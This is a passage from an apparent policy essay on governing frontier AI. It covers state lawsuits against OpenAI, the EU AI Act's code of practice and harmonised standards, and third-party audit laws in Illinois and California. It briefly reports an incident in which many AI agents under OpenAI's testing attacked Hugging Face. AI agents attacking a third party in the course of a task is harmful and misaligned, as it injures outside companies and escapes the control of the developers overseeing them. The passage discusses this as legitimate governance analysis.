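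Other states can act if California or the FTC does not. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states has demanded answers about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Eight attorneys general had already sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks. They "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules", write Taylor, Friedman and Matelis in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). With this many prosecutors, one official's inaction does not protect a developer from the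 others, but courts in different states may reach different conclusions about what the same developer should have done.

### Judging case by case or setting rules in advance

If California wins, a judge with no special training in the subject will decide, after the event, what counts as adequate monitoring of an AI agent. The legislature left that question to developers. California's trial judges do face elections, but many are first appointed, voters rarely have a choice of candidates, and nobody elects judges for their views on AI safety.

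A lawsuit has some advantages over a rule. Legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident before anyone had seen hundreds of agents attack a company together. The Unfair Competition Law covers the attack anyway, because it does not list the ways a business can behave unfairly. A court can also look at internal records and question witnesses under oath, so it may learn far more about one incident than a legislative committee would.

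Developers can fairly object that they cannot follow a standard that does not exist yet. Bonta, quoted by NPR, answers that nobody may "build or test things that can hurt people" unless they have proper safeguards. Few people would disagree, but an engineer cannot use that principle to judge whether her sandbox is good enough. The car and toy makers he cites as examples have detailed safety standards to follow as well as a general duty to be careful.

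Lawsuits can also discourage candour. Bonta drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Reuters notes that in September OpenAI had adopted a policy of reporting incidents even when it was unsure that they were significant. Other developers may decide to publish less so that prosecutors have less to quote. A reporting rule set in advance, with penalties for failing to report, would make that strategy riskier, but SB 53's rule is too narrow to help much.

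The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and argued that lawsuits work well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for any harm will look for sensible precautions itself. Lawsuits work badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when victims could not prove who caused it. Frontier developers do know more about their risks than officials, but a company cannot compensate for thousands of deaths, and investigators might never trace a pathogen back to the model that helped someone make it.

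Case-by-case judgment therefore suits incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where the damage was limited, the victim could identify the attacker and both companies investigated. A judgment would come too late to be much use against the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. An injunction could do some good before a catastrophe, because it would set rules for OpenAI's future tests. But most large civil cases settle. If this one does, Bonta's lawyers and OpenAI's will probably write those rules between them, and the settlement will not bind other developers.

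## European codes of practice and technical standards

The European Union wrote its rules for AI in advance, so companies there do not have to wait for a court case to learn what they must do. But the legislators who passed the AI Act in 2024 stated most of its duties in general terms and left others to supply the detail. Independent experts wrote a *code of practice* for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Private standards bodies are writing *harmonised standards* for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

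### General duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having *systemic risk*. Providers must test these models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

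The European Commission explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A model trained with less computing can still be general-purpose, but its provider then normally has only the duties in Article 53. This computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and the Act has no revenue threshold, so Article 55 can cover companies too small for SB 53's main duties.

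Unlike SB 53, Article 55 also imposes a public duty to reduce risk that applies whatever a company has promised. A developer that kept to its own very high thresholds could still break Article 55 if it left a serious risk unmitigated. But the Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough or which tests reflect the state of the art. Article 56 therefore has the AI Office, part of the Commission, encourage and facilitate codes of practice that spell this out.

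Legislators had a good reason not to write the details themselves. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) recall that European officials spent over a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would have one use. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose AI. A test protocol written into the Act would probably have become outdated just as quickly. But the pace of change is a weaker reason for letting others decide how much risk the public should accept, since the answer need not change with every new model.

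### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part in three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission. They sent over 1,600 written submissions, and the experts also drew on feedback from 40 workshops.

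The consultation was broad, but participants could only comment. For example, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited written feedback from working group members and observers through a survey sent by the organisers. The experts decided what to do with the answers. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

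This process was more careful than the one in California, where the legislature rewrote and passed SB 53 within a week, and it rates well on what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy. Its input legitimacy is weaker, because voters did not choose the experts and the European Parliament did not vote on the text. However, the Commission and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, had to assess whether the code was adequate, and they decided that it was.

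The Act originally also let the Commission approve a code through an *implementing act*, a type of binding EU decision on which a committee of national representatives normally votes. Approval would give the code general validity within the EU, according to the European Commission's guidance on a different code. In July 2026 legislators removed this option through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and so do not need formal approval.

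This change had mixed effects on democratic control. National governments lost a formal vote in which they might have blocked a code, but the Commission also lost a way to extend a code written by appointed experts to companies that had rejected it.

### What the safety chapter takes from company frameworks

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright help providers show that they comply with Article 53. The third, on safety and security, concerns Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Each signatory to this chapter commits to writing a "Safety and Security Framework", whose main parts closely follow the frameworks that companies had already published.

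| Part of a company framework | What signatories of the code commit to do |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Define levels of risk, based on what a model can do, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Test | Evaluate the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff |
| Safeguard | Introduce safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable |
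| Rule for halting | Go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they find its risks acceptable |

The last row contains the halting rule that California's legislature left out of its list. However, each signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them to the AI Office, which can object, but the experts did not set a common limit for all models.

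The code is also much stricter than SB 53 about stolen models. A signatory must report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has been hurt. California's legislature dropped that case from its definition of an incident.

The AI Office will learn more about a model than California's officials do. Signatories of the code give the office their full framework and, before releasing each model, a report on its risks and safeguards. The European public may learn less than the Californian public, because signatories need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

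Borrowing from company frameworks let the experts start from methods that had already been tried, but it also risks the over-socialisation of law that Teubner warned about. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices", and a handful of companies largely determine the state of the art.

A code limited to practices that at least one company has already tried could still demand far more than a typical framework. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and the best practices from them would together score three times the median.

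### Who signed, and what a signature changes

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 all five were still on the European Commission's list of 21 full signatories, as were Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI.

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the code, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

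Meta must still comply with the Act, and the Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations of its own. Signing mainly changes how the Commission supervises a company:

- For a signatory, the Commission concentrates on checking whether the company follows the code.
- A company that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act.
- It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works.

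The European Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the voluntary code compare their measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. The code has therefore become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, such as Meta, which may have to describe its safety work by reference to the code.

A company can withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and if it updates the code, signatories can decide whether to sign the new version. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The regulator and the companies could easily end up using it to settle what a vague commitment means, long before a court considers the question.

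### Fines and enforcement so far

The European Union's *Article 101* (2024) lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act. Breaking the code is not by itself grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

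The Commission can also impose these fines on a provider that ignores a request for documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. SB 53 does not give any official these powers to investigate, and they are probably a bigger advance on the Californian law than the size of the fine. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

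It is still hard to judge how strictly the Commission will use these powers. Its power to fine these providers began only on 2 August 2026. During the previous year, the AI Office had promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and consider its reply, so even a case begun on the first possible day could take many months.

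### How a technical standard gains legal effect

For high-risk systems the Act relies on technical standards. These systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act requires their providers to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A harmonised standard turns such a requirement into something an engineer can follow:

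1. The Commission asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard.
2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, drafts it.
3. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, comment and vote on the draft.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard meets the legal requirements and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a *presumption of conformity*.

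Suppose a standard describes how a recruiter must be able to overrule software that rejects applicants. A provider that follows the standard can presume that it has met the legal duty the standard covers. An authority that still thinks the recruiter has too little control must show why. A provider that doesn't follow the standard must itself show that its design satisfies the Act.

Companies may choose either route, but most will want the presumption. Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that this gives standards "de facto regulatory force" even though they are not formally binding. That force is greatest when following a standard also lets a company avoid an outside inspection, as it can for some biometric systems.

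The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, before the Act became law, and only for high-risk systems. No harmonised standard yet covers general-purpose models. The European Union's *Article 55, EU AI Act* (2024) allows for one, which would give developers such as OpenAI a presumption of conformity that the code of practice does not provide. Companies can rely on the code until such a standard exists, so a standards committee may eventually take over part of the thirteen experts' role.

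### Late standards and a postponed law

JTC 21 missed its deadline of the end of April 2025, which was set more than a year before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures to speed up the work. One of them lets a draft go straight to publication if national bodies approve it at the consultation stage, skipping the usual final vote and the chance it gives members to reconsider the text.

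A 2026 European Union regulation postponed the start of the rules for AI uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators blamed late technical standards, as well as delays in preparing official guidance and in setting up the national authorities that will supervise companies.

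The Act did not require legislators to wait for JTC 21. A company can comply with a legal duty before a standard for it exists, and the Commission may adopt its own *common specifications* if the standards bodies fail to produce standards. But the specifications were late too, and legislators worried that companies would face much higher costs without clear instructions.

So a private committee's missed deadline helped to postpone protections that an elected parliament had voted for. The committee could not order the delay. The European Parliament and national governments approved the new dates through the ordinary legislative procedure, and voters can blame them for that decision. But legislators could not write the missing standards themselves, so they had to choose between rules that companies said they could not follow and no rules for another year or more.

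Mueller and Yoo would say that slow standards can be better than hasty ones. They recall that in the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) tried to plan a complete set of rules for computer networks before engineers knew what worked. Many governments backed the result, but it was too complicated, and the protocols now used on the internet won because engineers had tested them in practice. Tests for AI bias or robustness are still immature, so a standard rushed out in 2025 might have given legal protection to companies using poor methods.

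### Who sits on the drafting committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted JTC 21's members by employer for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

The group opposes the industry's role in standard-setting, so it had a reason to choose broad categories. Combining consultants with company staff raises the corporate share, although a consultant may have public clients or know the subject well. The count also measures only attendance. National standards bodies vote on European standards, while European groups representing consumers and workers can help draft them but cannot vote.

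Still, a headcount may understate the influence of large companies. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, acknowledge that big firms often employ people who work only on standards. These specialists can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own, while a consumer group may struggle to pay for one person to attend. Mueller and Yoo also point out that companies want different things. A chip maker and a small developer may disagree about what a standard should require, but their disagreement does little to help a job applicant whose interests neither company shares.

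The consensus rule adds to the problem. Standards bodies aim for consensus, which requires that no important group sustains its opposition, not that everyone agrees. Mueller and Yoo imagine a committee in which civil society groups make up 15% of participants and most of them object to a proposal. The committee could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, civil society's share of JTC 21 is below 15%.

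### Three rulings on delegated rules

EU court rulings set the main legal limits on how much power public institutions can hand over to bodies like these. None of the three cases below concerned AI.

**Meroni (1958).** The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, regulated Europe's coal and steel industries. It let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if their use could be reviewed against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy.

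Under this principle, a committee could safely decide how an AI system should record its activity, but deciding how much discrimination is tolerable in hiring software looks more like policy. The usual defence of harmonised standards is that they are voluntary and that the Commission ultimately decides whether to cite them. The Court also relaxed its approach somewhat in 2014, when it allowed an EU agency to ban certain risky financial trades in emergencies because legislation closely limited that power. The Meroni ruling therefore does not make JTC 21 unlawful, but it gives the Commission a reason to make the value judgements itself and to check a standard properly before citing it.

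**James Elliott (2016).** After James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin, cracks appeared in its floors and walls. The company blamed the crushed stone that Irish Asphalt had supplied for the foundations. The contract referred to an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the European standard. The Court of Justice ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. The judges stressed that the Commission had requested the standard, supervised its preparation and published the reference that gave it legal effect.

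This ruling gives courts more control over AI standards. If a provider and an authority disagree about what a cited standard means, a national court can ask the Court of Justice to decide. The Court also limited the presumption of conformity, holding that the Irish judges did not have to treat the standard as proof of whether the stone was good enough under the contract. A company that follows an AI standard could likewise face a claim from a customer over a faulty product.

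The same reasoning probably does not apply to the code of practice. In James Elliott, the presumption of conformity was central to the standard's legal effect, and legislators stated in the 2026 regulation that codes do not provide this presumption.

In **Public.Resource.Org (2024)**, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on the safety of toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. Standards bodies normally sell their texts to fund their work. The Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them. It did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright.

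Once the Commission cites an AI standard, then, a job applicant or a journalist should be able to request the text for free. This right covers only finished standards that have become part of EU law, so it comes too late to influence what they contain. It also doesn't cover ordinary international standards, such as ISO's main standard on managing AI, which costs 199 Swiss francs. Mueller and Yoo criticise that price, even though they want such standards to play a larger role. The code of practice, by contrast, is free for anyone to download.

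### Technical expertise and public choice

Unver, a legal scholar at the University of Hertfordshire, argues that harmonised standards do little to fix the *democratic deficit* in AI governance, meaning the lack of public influence over decisions that affect people's lives. Companies and specialists find it easier to take part in writing standards than the people they affect. Committees tend to spend more time on what is technically feasible and useful to the market than on what is fair. Standards bodies also do not answer directly to voters.

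The article draws on democratic theory and earlier research, and does not report new evidence about how JTC 21 works. It covers codes of conduct, which are promises that providers of less risky systems can make, but not the code of practice for general-purpose models. Some of its criticisms would need adjusting to apply to that code, which had a much wider consultation and has a regulator that can impose fines.

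Unver's point about accountability is correct for direct control, but elected politicians can influence standards indirectly. The European Parliament or any member state can formally object that a harmonised standard does not meet the legal requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to cite, restrict or withdraw it. Such objections depend on someone in a parliament or ministry reading a long technical document and noticing the problem.

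Mueller and Yoo defend private standards as the best of several imperfect options. They agree that an ideal regulator would be expert, fast and democratically accountable, but since none exists, they compare private standards with real governments. Governments struggle to hire specialists when new AI PhD graduates can earn as much as $800,000 a year. Government rules stop at the border and take years to change. Companies also lobby legislators and agencies, so moving a decision into government does not remove the companies' influence.

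Their most distinctive argument is that private standards bodies face competition. Companies can ignore a bad private standard and engineers can go elsewhere, whereas everyone must follow a bad government rule until the government changes it. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, became frustrated with slow progress at one standards body and helped to found another.

The argument does not apply well to harmonised standards. JTC 21 has no real competitor, because only a standard cited by the Commission gives a company the presumption of conformity. The Act gives privately written standards a legal advantage, which weakens the freedom to leave that Mueller and Yoo rely on. Their argument is much better suited to standards that companies adopt entirely by choice.

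It also depends more on elected government than it first appears to. Mueller and Yoo argue that bad publicity, lawsuits and the threat of legislation would keep companies from simply choosing the weakest standard. But the threat of legislation works only if companies believe that politicians are able and willing to act. They have less reason to believe this now that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, partly because standards were late.

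Mueller and Yoo disagree with Unver less about the role of values than it seems. They accept that a test for bias involves a judgement about how much discrimination is acceptable. They think leaving such judgements to a narrow, unaccountable group would be politically unsustainable, so they would make standards bodies more open and balanced. Unver wants formal public oversight as well, including guaranteed places for public-interest representatives. Mueller and Yoo's improvements would probably be enough for a standard on file formats. But Unver's argument is stronger for a standard that carries legal weight and helps determine who gets a job interview, because people who lose out cannot choose a different standard.

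### The five questions

| Question | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Legislators wrote the duties; thirteen appointed experts wrote the code; each signatory writes its own framework | Legislators wrote the duties; JTC 21 drafts the standards and national standards bodies vote on them |
| Who can demand an explanation? | The Commission, which can also test the model | National authorities, from companies; the Commission, from the standards bodies |
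| Who judges? | The Commission, with appeal to EU judges | The company itself or an outside assessor at first; then national authorities and courts |
| Who can punish? | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act | National authorities, for breaking the Act |
| Who can change the rule? | The AI Office can organise an update, which signatories may accept or refuse; legislators can change the duties | The standards bodies can revise a standard; the Commission can withdraw its citation; legislators can change the duties |

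The Commission holds most of the power over general-purpose models. It picked the experts, helped decide that their code was adequate, and now investigates and punishes companies. Voters do not elect the commissioners, but the European Parliament must approve them and can dismiss them all together by a two-thirds majority. Dismissing the whole Commission is a blunt way to correct a mistake about one AI model, but Parliament's powers give elected representatives some control over the people who enforce the code, which they do not have over the members of JTC 21.

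## Private auditors as judges of compliance

The European Commission's own officials check whether developers of general-purpose models obey the AI Act. From 2028, Illinois will rely on private auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. California has passed two laws on who may do this kind of work, and the companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire external auditors too.

An auditor's job is to compare what a company did with a rule that someone else wrote, but when the rule is vague, she in effect writes it herself, although no legislature asked her to. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test for biological risk before every release, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 60%. The auditor can check the date of the test and the score. But if the developer promises only "adequate" safeguards, she must decide what counts as adequate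 before she can tell whether it kept its word. The developer will then design next year's safeguards to satisfy her, and other auditors may copy her interpretation.

Financial auditors have this problem less often because they check accounts against detailed standards. In the United States, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes these standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, recognises them and can override them. Frontier safety has no comparable standards. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had come up in an Illinois audit, an auditor paid by OpenAI would have had to decide whether the framework required the extra safeguards.

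### The Illinois audit

The statute passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer, whichever is later. The developer picks the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result.

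These rules leave some gaps. A developer can replace a critical auditor with a more forgiving one the following year. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. The statute also does not stop an auditor from taking a job with the developer afterwards.

The audit covers one section of the statute, which requires developers to follow their frameworks, issue transparency reports and summarize internal risks, and bans false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check them unless the developer's framework deals with them. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are safe, so a developer with very high thresholds passes if it keeps to them.

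The auditor must say in her report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. She must also set out her methods and any conflicts of interest. She may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can make her read this material on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets but make her work harder for anyone else to check.

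Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets or security as in California, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow.

The statute gives officials access to the auditor's report only "with redactions", even if they ask for more. This contradicts the legal news site National Law Review, which reports that officials receive the full version. The statute also exempts any unredacted copy in officials' possession from the public records law, so legislators may have expected them to obtain one occasionally, perhaps through a lawsuit. Only the auditor and the audited company are certain to see the full report.

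A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that breaks its framework. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty of its own, though it would give the attorney general a reason to investigate. The statute sets no penalty for careless auditing.

Despite these weaknesses, under the Illinois audit someone from outside the company will compare its framework with its internal records once a year, a check that California lacks.

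### California's two laws

SB 813 concerns *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs, which assess the risks of AI systems. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them, according to the enacted text as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. To be chosen by the state, an applicant must show that it is competent and independent, and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes for measuring safety.

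The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations, among others, "as appropriate", so they have no guaranteed place. Once designated, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, along with any funding changes that bear on its independence.

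Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but those that do get a small legal benefit. If someone later sues over harm from the system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit as evidence that it took care, but the court can still find otherwise.

Under the original bill, certification could have protected developers from liability in civil suits, according to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Removing that protection kept injured people's access to the courts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a later version that would have created a state commission and distinguished ordinary audits from assessments against "an advanced safety standard". Legislators dropped the commission, which left no public body whose main job is to write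 the standards.

AB 1405 covers a different kind of work, audits of whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without joining a public register, according to the enacted text, which CalMatters publishes. Auditors send the agency a description of their services, qualifications and procedures but do not have to pass a test, so the register is not a licence in the usual sense. Still, the agency can adopt further professional standards, investigate complaints and remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

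The independence rules in AB 1405 are tighter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not review a system it helped design or operate, or assign to an audit anyone who worked on the same subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. But the audit report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to show it to the state or the public. SB 53 does not require audits, so California currently has rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them.

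Other legislatures are considering stronger measures. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license IVOs, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require independent audits under a uniform national standard, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. The bill was still before House committees in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service,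 described federal legislation as stalled.

Under Obernolte and Trahan's bill, licensed IVOs would have to ensure both "the adequacy of the framework" and the developer's compliance with it, according to a lawmakers' summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. This would close the largest gap in the Illinois audit, because a developer could no longer pass by following a weak framework. It would also let private verifiers decide how much safety is enough, unless Congress or an agency first defined "adequate".

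### Two designs for licensed private regulators

Some scholars would openly give private bodies more of the work of regulation, under public control. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, but that leaving the task to industry lets private actors make choices about values that should be left to elected governments. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which their scheme could regulate.

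Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a "reasonably low" number of accidents by self-driving cars. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and get a licence only if they can show that their methods work. Every company covered by the law must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write requirements, monitor the company and penalise violations. The regulators compete for customers, which should encourage them to invent better and cheaper methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions.

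In Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme:

1. The government licenses several private bodies, each with its own standards.
2. A developer may ask one of them to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care.
3. A certified developer gets a *safe harbour*, which protects it from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models.
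4. The developer loses this protection if the private body withdraws its certificate, and reckless or deceitful conduct is never protected.
5. The government can revoke the licence of a private body that ignores violations.

The safe harbour would greatly benefit a developer that fears being sued when a customer uses its model for a cyberattack. It would not have helped OpenAI much after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own tests caused that attack, and Ball would leave consumer protection law in place. But a person harmed by a customer's misuse would lose the right to sue a certified developer, even though she had no say in the certification. On Bovens's definition, she would lose a forum in which the developer had to explain itself.

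### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

Both designs let a company choose who regulates it, so a private regulator that asks for expensive safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. If other regulators then relax their standards to avoid losing customers too, competition will have made regulation worse.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would make rules to protect the integrity of the market and audit private regulators against the outcomes it had set, so a lenient regulator would risk its licence. They accept that regulatory markets will not always work. Ball similarly relies on the threat of the government shutting down a lax certifier. Developers would also have something to lose, because the certifier's clients would presumably have to satisfy a stricter one to stay protected.

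Private regulation works only if the government can recognise a lax regulator. This is fairly easy for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare accident rates. It is much harder for catastrophes that have never happened, since every regulator would have a perfect record until the first disaster. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the expertise it was assumed to lack. In many industries, it could still save effort by supervising ten regulators instead of thousands of companies, but frontier AI has so few developers that it would save little.

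Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often well above it. In a field experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random to half of the factories, chosen at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

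AI auditors may be less compromised than those in Gujarat, who charged very little and mostly had no reputation to protect. But the Gujarat auditors were checking against a clear numerical limit and still misreported the results in their clients' favour. An AI auditor who has to interpret "substantially complied" has much more room to please a client without lying. None of the American laws assigns auditors to developers or pays them from a common fund, although both would be easy to arrange with so few large developers.

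### How financial auditing changed after Enron

American law has required listed companies to have independent audits since the 1930s. The companies choose and pay their auditors, as AI developers will in Illinois. By the 1990s, the large accounting firms also earned a great deal by advising the companies they audited. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

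The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's collapse as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. That risk gives other firms good reason to be careful, but Andersen faced the same risk and still approved Enron's accounts. A partner who depends on one big client may value this year's fee more than the firm's long-term reputation.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers auditors, sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and punishes violations. The SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its rules. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate off a client after five years, and gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors instead of managers.

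Some audits remain unreliable despite oversight. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Without inspections, nobody outside the firms would know about these failures.

Illinois has adopted an audit requirement, but no public body will inspect the auditors' work or set standards for it, and the law does not require auditors to rotate. California has adopted part of this oversight but does not require an audit. A state that combined the two approaches would be closer to the system for financial audits after 2002, though it would still lack anything like the accounting standards.

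### Constitutional limits on private power

The US Constitution restricts Congress's power to hand government authority to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of a majority of miners agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies regulate competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a public commission set them.

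*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the board that Congress had created after Enron. The board was set up as a private non-profit corporation, but both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could remove its members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause too. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and let the board continue.

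In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to estimate how much money the fund needs, and the estimate affects what telecoms companies must pay. The challengers argued that the FCC simply approved the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advised the FCC, which made the final decision.

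These cases suggest that Congress could safely require developers to hire licensed auditors if a public agency decided how to act on the auditors' findings. A law would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if a private verifier could block a model's release without official review, especially if rival developers helped run the verifier. The Illinois law faces little legal risk. The limit on Congress does not apply to state legislatures, and although state constitutions and the right to due process also impose limits, an Illinois auditor only gives an opinion, and the attorney general and a court decide whether to penalise the developer.

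But the constitutional test protects democratic accountability only weakly, because it mainly concerns who has the formal power to decide. An agency with three AI specialists could approve every recommendation the verifiers make and still count as the final decision-maker. Legislators who want the agency's approval to be a real check have to pay for enough experts at the agency to challenge those recommendations.

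### A small pool of experts

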